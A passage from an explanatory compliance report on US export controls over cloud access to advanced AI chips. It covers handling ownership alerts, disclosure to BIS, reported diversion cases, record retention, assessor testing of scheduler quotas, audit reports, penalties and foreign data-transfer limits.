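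The provider can't ignore the smaller tenants entirely. If the other ten concealed customers had eight H200s each, they would have 80 chips, or 1,266,560 TPP, which is slightly more than the 10% safety margin in its quota.

The provider can easily measure its false-alarm rate by counting the alerts it investigates and clears. Its catch rate is much harder to measure because it doesn't know which customers it missed. To estimate it, the provider could have a contractor open a few test accounts that don't disclose a known foreign parent, then count how many the system flags. If the system runs every month, it can also flag the same 200 honest tenants each time. The provider should record why it cleared each one and raise the alert again only when something changes.

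### From an alert to a possible disclosure

Suppose that in March 2027 the software flags the Dutch company because its invoices are now paid by a company in Hong Kong and its administrator has asked to add an email domain belonging to a group in Shenzhen. There could be an innocent explanation. For example, the Dutch company may have a large new client that pays some of its costs directly.

The reviewer should first **query** the customer about who owns the company today, who employs the people at the new domain and why someone else is paying. She should also ask for documents that she can confirm with a third party. Two working days is a reasonable deadline for a customer with 800 accelerators. If the file already contains signs of deliberate fraud, she should talk to a lawyer before contacting the customer, because a question could prompt the customer to destroy evidence.

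While she waits, she can **restrict** the account. At a minimum, she refuses the new domain and blocks any increase in chips or users. She can also change the tenant's status to "unverified", which makes its 800 chips count against the quota. If Tenant A's 400 are the only others in the count, the quota has room for 280 more, so the provider would have to take back 520 chips, or 65 servers. That is harsh treatment for one unexplained payment. Because the licence requirement depends on knowledge, the provider can reasonably leave existing jobs running for two days while it waits for an answer, but doing so is much harder to justify after the deadline.

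Suppose the customer replies on time that the Shenzhen group bought it in January and that nobody remembered the notice clause. The provider should suspend access to the excess chips as soon as the engineers have had a chance to save their work. The Dutch company is a covered customer, but it may be able to keep 280 chips under the quota if the lawyer finds no other obstacle. The provider should suspend the whole account if the customer refuses to answer, sends forged documents, or turns out to have an owner that the provider may not serve.

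The provider has to start preserving records as soon as the alert is raised, before the reviewer sends her first question. It should stop the automatic deletion of logs and copy the tenant's status history, scheduler records, contract, invoices and correspondence, including the sales team's messages. Servers are routinely wiped between tenants, which could destroy evidence within minutes of the suspension. The provider should keep the storage from the 65 servers, without reading it, until a lawyer decides what to do with it.

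The next step is to **take legal advice** on what happened between January and March. During those weeks covered customers had access to 1,200 H200s, or 18,998,400 TPP, and the provider had no licence. The provider's legal position depends heavily on whether anybody at the company knew about the sale. If a salesperson emailed the customer in January to congratulate it, the provider will find it hard to claim ignorance. The lawyer also has to consider General Prohibition Ten, the EAR rule that forbids a company to keep using, servicing or transferring an item when it knows that a violation has occurred in connection with it. In some cases the provider may need BIS's permission before it can rent those chips to anyone else.

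Finally, the provider should **consider disclosure to BIS**. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, but generally only if the company discloses before the government learns of the conduct from someone else. A provider that expects to apply for licences has another reason to disclose, because the application could raise the same questions. But disclosure also gives investigators a detailed account of conduct that may have been lawful, and it can lead to claims from customers or questions from other governments. Disclosure is a good option for a two-month overrun that the provider discovered itself, stopped within days and can fully document. If the lawyer concludes that there was no violation, the provider can keep the analysis on file instead.

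If the customer's explanation had been innocent, the reviewer would restore its status the same day and record the reason.

### Reported cases before the new rule

Until 19 November 2026, it was generally lawful to rent computing time to a Chinese customer without a US licence, but unlawful to send chips to China without a required licence. News reports often describe both as getting around export controls, which can make lawful rental sound like smuggling.

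**Resellers of American clouds.** In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese public tender documents, in which at least 11 organisations sought American cloud services or restricted American technology. Four of the organisations named Amazon's cloud and got it through Chinese intermediaries. One document showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 19 chips for a month.

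Reuters reported no finding that Amazon or the university had broken the law. The rental was not an export under BIS's opinions, and Amazon said it complied with applicable laws. An order of that size would not reach the § 744.24 threshold today either. A provider that wanted to identify the real user could have asked the intermediary for its list of end customers. It could also have searched Chinese tender databases for its own name, since the documents were public.

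*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a newly registered Malaysian company. If each server held eight H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, the company had about 2,400 chips and 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold.

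This account comes from the press. The rental would not have needed a licence merely because the user was Chinese. The missing control was a new ownership check when the contract changed hands. Anyone in the supply chain who did not already know who the user was could have traced the new Malaysian customer's owners, or asked why the same engineers were now working for a different company.

**Indonesia.** In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the servers. At 36,000 TPP per chip, the cluster would have about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

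INF Tech was openly the customer, so there was no hidden user to find. Legally, whether Indosat's supplier shipped the chips "for" a Chinese company depends on the disputed reading of the older control. Under § 744.24, a supplier that knew about such an arrangement would need a licence, and an existing cluster of that size that still serves a Chinese company is subject to the February 2027 deadline.

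**Alibaba and the Johor data center.** The seven companies that Commerce listed in November 2026 include Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore and Speedmatrix. *The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC and Reuters, identifies Apex as an Alibaba subsidiary, although the listing rule does not name Apex's parent.

Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips, and said it would use all legal means to protect its rights. Operating chips in Malaysia for a Chinese company was not necessarily illegal before the new rule, and the listing does not prove that either company broke the law. An ordinary check of Apex's owners should have revealed its link to Alibaba, but a check of Speedmatrix's shareholders might have missed Alibaba if Alibaba was only a client. The data center could have asked Speedmatrix for a list of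 its end customers and compared it with the accounts that administered the servers and the companies that paid for them.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that, according to ABC News, supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, instead describes the suspicion as selling remote access to Chinese companies. The difference matters legally because most such sales needed no US licence at the time, while diverting restricted chips to China was a serious offence.

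The investigation of Megaspeed has not yet produced a public finding. According to the official timeline, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In their joint statement of 17 November 2026, the two departments promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but did not say how many chips Megaspeed had bought, how many the inspectors had counted, or whether any were missing.

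Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List six days later (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Megaspeed and the other six companies now need a licence for every item covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The stated reason is a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny notes that this is not a finding that diversion occurred, and it found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

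Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The government had already confirmed that it was looking into "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Separately, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. Such a case concerns where hardware went rather than who used it, which a provider's sign-in records show.

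The two suspicions about Megaspeed require different checks. A supplier or investigator would check whether chips had left Malaysia by comparing serial numbers in the sales records with the machines on site and testing whether each chip still responded from there. To find out who was renting the remaining chips, the companies hosting Megaspeed's servers in their data centers could have required its end-customer list and audited it. Neither the joint statement nor Bot Mutiny's account of the listing describes what those companies asked Megaspeed.

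Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export controls seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and verify its compliance practices. If the law firm counts every chip and matches it to a purchase record, it can show whether any are missing. To show who used the chips, it will also need Megaspeed's customer files, scheduler records and sign-in logs from the years in question.

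## The documents that show the controls work

Megaspeed's law firm can work out who used the company's chips only if someone kept records. Before a provider grants anyone access, it should therefore decide which evidence records to create. An evidence record is a dated document, log or setting that lets an outsider check that a control existed and worked.

Companies must file some records with BIS and keep others in case BIS asks for them. A chip supplier, an auditor or a licensing officer may also want records that no rule requires, and a provider without them may find it harder to buy chips.

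### What companies file with BIS

BIS described one filing in detail in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on selling H200s and similar chips to China and Macau. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must submit a set of certifications through SNAP-R, the agency's online licensing system. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications without them, unless the exporter commits to submitting them before the chips leave the United States.

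Several certifications concern remote access. One requires the exporter to get a description of know-your-customer procedures from the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, and pass it to BIS. Another requires the exporter to list the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

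For a cloud company in Shanghai, that list could include nearly every customer. The word "intended" presumably limits it to customers the company already expects, but BIS does not explain how an exporter should add customers who sign up later. A cautious exporter would require the cloud company to report them. The eight places also differ from Country Group D:5. Myanmar, for example, is in D:5 but not on the January list. A provider's records should therefore name the country of each customer's parent, not only mark the customer "covered".

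The company should describe its procedures specifically enough for somebody to test them. A licensing officer learns very little from "We screen all customers against applicable lists". A better version would state that every tenant starts with a limit of zero, that a reviewer traces its owners to the ultimate parent, and that two people must approve any increase. The company should describe only what it does, because BIS plans to confirm the accuracy of the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate".

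The certifications that don't deal with remote access are mostly about the chips. The exporter must report how many it has shipped to American customers and show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has sent to American customers in the same product. It must also describe the consignee's physical security and hire an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the performance of the chips in every shipment, though the laboratory can test a sample. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, which seems too short for one that has to name a cloud company's remote users.

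The provider in Japan doesn't have to file any of this, because it isn't exporting to China. But it needs a licence under § 744.24 if it wants to give Tenants A and B 400 H200s each across linked sites. BIS will review such applications case by case, so the provider should explain why its plan is safe. It would make sense to name both tenants and their ultimate parents, state their combined computing power, describe what each will do with the chips, and attach the policy that limits them. The provider should also say whether it considers Tokyo and Osaka linked, and why.

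The November 2026 rule also adds a reporting requirement. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country licence requirement only if the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster explain that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report it. An American cloud company in Johor may depend on its supplier to report new shipments, but would have to report the move itself if it brought its own chips there from Thailand.

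Both companies should plan to report monthly and check Part 743 of the EAR, which the rule amends, for the exact contents and deadlines. The cloud company can help by sending its supplier proof that its parent company is American, the site's address and the serial numbers of the chips that arrived. If it closes its inventory at the end of each month, it can prepare each report from those figures instead of counting the chips again.

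The exemption for recommender systems may also depend on a report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), it covers only computing used exclusively for such systems, and only when a company meets reporting requirements. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention the reporting condition, so a provider should confirm it in the text of § 744.24. A provider that separates its exempt capacity but doesn't file the report could fail to qualify.

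Other governments may require documents too. EconoTimes reports that since July 2025 Malaysia has required its own permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. An operator there that sends 100 accelerators to Singapore might need a Malaysian permit as well as a US licence, and should keep both with the chips' serial numbers.

### What to keep, and for how long

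The five-year retention period in Part 762 of the EAR starts at the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport or diversion, and the end of the transaction. A company that counts from an earlier event can destroy records too soon.

Suppose the provider received Tenant A's H200s in March 2026, and Tenant A uses them from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2028. The provider should keep its records until 30 November 2033, five years after Tenant A's access ends. If it counted from the shipment instead, it would delete them too early, in March 2031. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, the provider can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years.

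Part 762 may not apply to all of Tenant A's records. While covered customers stay below the threshold, renting chips to them may involve no export, reexport or transfer, so the law may not require the provider to keep the scheduler's logs. But those logs are the best proof that covered customers stayed below the threshold. The November 2026 rule also amends Part 762, so the provider should check whether it now has to keep particular records for § 744.24.

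Since March 2025, the Treasury Department has required companies under its sanctions rules to keep sanctions records longer, for ten years. A provider that checks export and sanctions lists in a single search will find it simplest to keep every result for that long.

Personal data should usually be kept for less time. The provider can keep monthly figures for each tenant, such as the number of active accounts and the countries they connected from, for the full five years. It might delete an individual engineer's sign-in history after one year unless it needs the history for an alert, an investigation or a specific legal duty.

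Old logs also have to be readable and trustworthy. If the provider replaces its scheduler in 2028, it should first convert the old logs to a common format and keep the table that matches chip numbers to servers. To show that nobody edited a log later, it can compute a hash of each day's file and send the hash to an outside auditor. If someone edited a 2026 log in 2030, after an investigation had begun, the file's hash would no longer match the one the auditor received. A matching hash doesn't prove that the original log was correct.

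The provider should also keep a record of its legal reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement of export controls and engaging less with industry. A provider may therefore have to decide for itself whether nightly backups link two sites. A dated memo with the facts, the lawyer's advice and the decision won't bind BIS, but it can help show that the provider didn't invent the argument after being caught.

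### The validated-end-user application as a model

A supplier has its own reasons to ask for evidence, because under both § 744.24 and the May 2025 policy statement from BIS, whether it needs a licence can depend on what it knows about how a data center will use the chips. It could reasonably ask the provider in Japan to disclose its ownership, its quota for covered customers and the highest total those customers have reached. The provider can answer most of this without naming its customers, and it can offer an assessor's letter if the supplier wants confirmation.

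A licensing officer may ask for much more. The best guide is the application that BIS designed in October 2024 for data centers seeking validated-end-user status. The applicant had to provide:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law forbade this or there were other exceptional circumstances;
- its business with companies on the main US restricted-party lists;
- its physical and logical security at each site, and its rules for employees' access;
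- an information security plan;
- its network design and service providers;
- its plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain; and
- its export-control training and compliance procedures.

The information security plan had to cover logging, staff and incident investigations, and state how much computing power each end use required. A cloud provider also had to include its baseline configuration and its process for managing tenants' identities and access. The provider in Japan could meet this requirement with the current version of its baseline, the policy that checks Tenant A's requests and the rules for changing a customer's status.

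The demand for "potential customers" is the least practical. A cloud provider may talk to hundreds of businesses that never sign a contract, and its sales team will not want to name them to a government. For a licence application, the provider could list customers that have signed or asked for a firm price, and describe the rest by country and size.

After approval, validated data centers had to report to BIS by 15 July and 15 January each year. They had to list the chips they had received and their arrival dates, describe how they were using their computing power, and list their customers and each customer's use. A typical entry for Tenant A might read "400 H200s reserved in Tokyo, 250 in use on average, image models, ultimate parent in Shenzhen". The data centers also had to let US officials review their records on site.

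BIS treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. The data center had to report any material change promptly, even while its application was pending. For example, if a Shenzhen group bought a large customer that the application had described as Dutch, the data center couldn't wait until the next report in July to disclose the purchase.

The programme also required the data center's national government to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then considered the application. BIS expected only about ten applications, which helps to explain how it could ask each applicant for so much.

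In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme's data center status into a universal version, for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and a national version, for particular locations, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, gave each version its own code in the government's export filing system. BIS has since rescinded the rule, so those codes may no longer work.

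The rescission might restore the 2024 programme, or BIS might have removed the data-center version, so a company should check the current § 748.15 before applying. If the 2024 version is back, it would be most useful to an operator in a country such as Malaysia, where chips need a licence because of their destination. The provider in Japan wouldn't need it for ordinary purchases.

On a plain reading, either operator would still need a § 744.24 licence to serve covered customers above the threshold, even with a validated data center. The 2024 text forbids a data center to use chips it receives under the programme for any activity described in Part 744, and BIS has put the new control in that part.

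### The evidence for Tenant A

The provider can organise its records around the legal questions an outsider is likely to ask. For Tenant A, we assume that Tokyo and Osaka are linked and that Tenant B has the 280 H200s left in the quota.

| Legal question | Control | Evidence record for Tenant A | Owner | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a covered customer? | Ownership review before access and every six months | Registry extracts, certified British Virgin Islands register, parent's annual report, dated decision | Compliance | Five years after it leaves |
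| Is anyone in the chain a barred or sanctioned party? | Daily screening | Names searched, date of each list, reason for clearing each near match | Compliance | Ten years after it leaves |
| Can covered customers pass 12 million TPP? | Quota of 10.8 million; 400 H200s for Tenant A | History of every limit and status, with the highest total each day | Cloud operations | Five years after it leaves |
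| Which chips could it use? | Scheduler refuses requests above its limit or outside Tokyo | Allocations matched to serial numbers, including refused requests | Cloud operations | Five years after it leaves |
| Is it passing access to others? | Resale clause and home-tenant check | Contract, approved email domains, monthly account summary, answers to questions | Account manager, with compliance | Five years after it leaves |
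| Did the controls stay on? | Baseline and five-minute drift checks | Baseline versions, approvals, alerts and repairs | Security engineering | Five years after it leaves |
| Did the chips reach Tokyo lawfully? | Check of supplier and classification | Purchase contract, serial numbers, licence or supplier's reason for not needing one | Purchasing | Five years after the chips leave the provider |

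The periods are sensible policy, and some go beyond what the law clearly requires. Each record's owner should be a specific person with a deputy. If "compliance" owns a record but nobody there is assigned to request a new shareholder register on 1 June 2027, the review will probably be late.

Records of refused requests deserve as much care as records of successful ones. If the scheduler rejected Tenant A's request for eight B200s because it exceeded the tenant's limit, the log entry shows that the limit was working at that moment. If the log contains no refusals for a year, everyone may have stayed within their limits, or somebody may have switched the check off.

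### How an assessor would test the controls

An assessor starts by choosing tenants to examine. A random sample is fair but a poor way to find a rare problem. Suppose 20 of the provider's 10,000 tenants are covered customers hiding their ownership. An assessor would have to sample about 1,400 tenants to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If ten of the 20 are among the 200 tenants with at least 64 accelerators, a random sample of 50 from that group gives about the same chance.

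He should therefore examine many large tenants outside the covered-customer total, a smaller random sample of the others, and every reseller that could push the total over the threshold. He should choose them himself from the scheduler's list, because a list from the compliance department could leave out a tenant that was never reviewed.

The assessor re-traces Tenant A's ownership from its registered name, without looking at the reviewer's notes. If he also arrives at the Shenzhen company, he compares the documents and dates. A certified register from 3 December would be a problem if Tenant A started its first job on 1 December, even though the reviewer reached the right answer. For customers that the reviewer cleared, he looks for the first link in the ownership chain that has no supporting document, such as an unsupported note that "parent appears to be Dutch".

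**Making a forbidden request.** To test the scheduler, the assessor asks the provider to create a test tenant with covered status and a limit of 126,656 TPP, the equivalent of eight H200s, in Tokyo. He shouldn't use Tenant A's own account, because a broken control could give a real covered customer more chips. He first requests eight H200s and confirms that the request succeeds. Without this step, a later refusal might mean only that the service was down.

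After releasing those chips, he asks for eight B200s. This is the same number of chips, but together they have 288,000 TPP, so the scheduler should refuse. He then tries eight H200s in Osaka, a request from another tenant's user, and a request after the test tenant's review date has passed. He also sends two valid requests for eight H200s at the same instant, and only one should succeed. He repeats the tests through the website, the programming interface and any managed service that can start servers, because an old interface may skip the new check.

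**Comparing settings with the baseline.** The assessor picks several systems and reads their settings directly while an engineer watches. He checks the default limit for new tenants, the policy for Tenant A and the rules for moving jobs. He picks a date from the previous quarter and asks which version of the baseline applied at noon that day. Finally, he changes a harmless setting on a test server and times how long the alert takes to arrive. If the provider promises five minutes and the alert arrives the next morning, its drift checks aren't working as described.

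**Reconciling chip-hours with invoices.** In a 30-day month, a reservation of 400 chips comes to 288,000 chip-hours. If Tenant A's invoice shows 299,520, the extra 11,520 chip-hours equal 16 more chips for the whole month. An engineer may have handed over two servers outside the scheduler, or the accounts department may have made a mistake. The assessor checks those servers' power records to find out which.

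Even when the totals match, the assessor needs the highest number of chips available to a tenant at any moment as well as the monthly sum. A tenant that had 800 chips for 15 days would also have 288,000 chip-hours, but it would have exceeded the § 744.24 threshold by itself. The assessor should also count every accelerator on site, whether allocated, idle or under repair, and compare the result with the purchase records, because free credits and staff projects use chips without producing an invoice.

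The assessor should judge an error by its effect on the total. Tenants A and B have 680 H200s between them. If the assessor finds a third covered customer with 60, the real total is 740 chips, or 11,715,680 TPP. The provider has broken its own quota but is still under the threshold. If the third customer had 80, the total would be 12,032,320 TPP, which is over the threshold, and the provider would need legal advice.

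The assessor's findings are more credible if he is independent. BIS already requires the laboratories that check chips bound for China to own no part of any company in the transaction and to gain nothing from the export except their fee. The provider could apply the same conditions to its assessor and have him report to its board instead of the sales department. BIS has no similar standard for people who check cloud customers and should set one.

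### What a SOC 2 or FedRAMP report proves

Many providers answer a request for evidence with a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an independent accounting firm checks a company's description of its system and its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

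A Type 2 report can be good evidence that the provider removes former employees' accounts, approves changes and investigates alarms. The auditor tests these controls and lists the exceptions, so a supplier doesn't have to repeat all of the work. But the standard criteria don't require the provider to trace a customer to its ultimate parent or calculate TPP, so an auditor could find no exceptions at a provider that had recorded Tenant A as a Singapore company and left its 400 chips out of the total.

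A reader should first check which dates and sites the report covers. A report covering Osaka from January to September 2026 contains no evidence about Tenant A's access in Tokyo in December 2026. The report may also exclude outside companies that run part of the service, such as the owner of the building. An auditor can give a clean opinion and still list individual exceptions. An exception about unauthorised changes to the scheduler matters more here than one about late staff training.

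The provider can ask the accounting firm to examine its export controls in addition to the usual criteria. The provider would need to write those controls precisely enough to test, for example "the scheduler refuses any request from a covered customer that exceeds its recorded TPP limit". This costs more than an ordinary report, but one good examination could satisfy several suppliers.

FedRAMP generally requires a more prescriptive set of security controls than SOC 2. A FedRAMP authorisation is stronger evidence than a provider's own questionnaire that the provider manages identities and settings carefully. But it applies only inside a defined boundary, which may cover just a separate American region built for government customers. The same provider's rented bare-metal cluster in Tokyo could be outside that boundary. Even inside it, the assessment doesn't establish whether a commercial customer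 has a parent company in Shenzhen.

A supplier should accept these reports for the controls they cover and ask separately about ownership, resale and computing power. Demanding a second full security audit would be wasteful when the supplier still needs to find out who the customers are.

### False certifications and penalties

The EAR forbid false or misleading statements to BIS, including those that reach it through someone else. If a provider tells its supplier that it has no covered customers, knowing this is untrue, and the supplier repeats it in a licence application, the provider can't defend itself by saying that it never wrote to BIS.

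The supplier's position depends partly on what it knew. It is much stronger if the supplier had checked the provider's documents and found nothing wrong than if its own engineer had just installed a cluster for a Chinese tenant. A company shouldn't present an incomplete check as certainty. "We traced the owners of every tenant with at least 64 accelerators by 1 December 2026" is more useful than "we have no concealed Chinese customers", which nobody can promise.

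A certification that is true when made can also become false later. Under the EAR, a statement to BIS remains in effect after it is made, and the company must report any material change. If the provider tells BIS that it reviews Tenant A's owners every six months and then misses the June review, it should complete the review, record the lapse and ask its lawyer whether to notify BIS. Backdating the review would be an offence, and much more serious than completing it late.

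The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty for each violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence individuals to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which might hurt a cloud provider more than a large fine because it could go several years without new chips or spare parts.

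It isn't clear how BIS would value an unlicensed change in who uses a chip. A Shenzhen group had owned the Dutch company with 800 H200s for about two months before the provider noticed. At $2 per chip-hour, 60 days of access would bring in about $2.3 million, and the maximum penalty, at twice that, would be $4.6 million. If BIS instead used the value of the chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, the transaction would be worth $24 million and the maximum would be $48 million. BIS normally considers factors such as cooperation and voluntary disclosure before setting a penalty, so the actual amount could be lower.

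§ 744.24 is too new for past cases to show what BIS will do, but a recent hardware case shows that a foreign company can face a large penalty over foreign-made goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced a settlement over sensors and automotive software that the German company had sent to Huawei and its affiliates from 2020 to 2024 without the required licences. The penalty was roughly half the items' value of about $72.4 million. The provider in Japan can't count on BIS overlooking it just because its office and chips are outside the United States.

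### When foreign law restricts disclosure

A provider may have evidence that BIS wants but be unable to send it lawfully. In the European Union, a foreign agency's demand for personal data does not by itself permit the transfer unless an international agreement supports it, although another legal ground may. A provider in Frankfurt should get legal advice before it sends BIS its engineers' names or a customer's sign-in records.

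The provider can often avoid the conflict by answering with company information first. The names of Tenant A's corporate owners, its limit and the number of chips it could use are mostly not personal data. If BIS needs to see that 300 accounts were active, the provider can replace the users' names with codes and keep the key in Germany. European privacy law still applies to the coded data, but the provider discloses less.

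China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. An exporter selling H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai needs that company's list of remote users for its export licence application. Before the exporter promises BIS a list, the cloud company should ask a Chinese lawyer whether the law covers a licensing request from BIS.

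The two US filings differ on such conflicts. Under the 2024 validated-end-user application, an applicant didn't have to list its customers if the law prohibited doing so, but the January 2026 certification has no similar exception for the list of remote users. An exporter that can't get the list therefore can't meet the conditions for case-by-case review, even if the consignee has a good legal reason for withholding it.

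Providers should deal with this in the customer's contract. The contract can state which company records may go to BIS, require the customer to obtain any approval it needs, and let an independent assessor inspect sensitive files where they are kept. An assessor in Tokyo could examine Tenant A's ownership documents and report the conclusion without sending copies abroad. BIS might still insist on the originals, so the provider should ask whether it will accept this arrangement when applying for a licence. If a customer's home law would prevent even an assessor from confirming who owns it, the provider should keep that customer's limit on restricted accelerators at zero.
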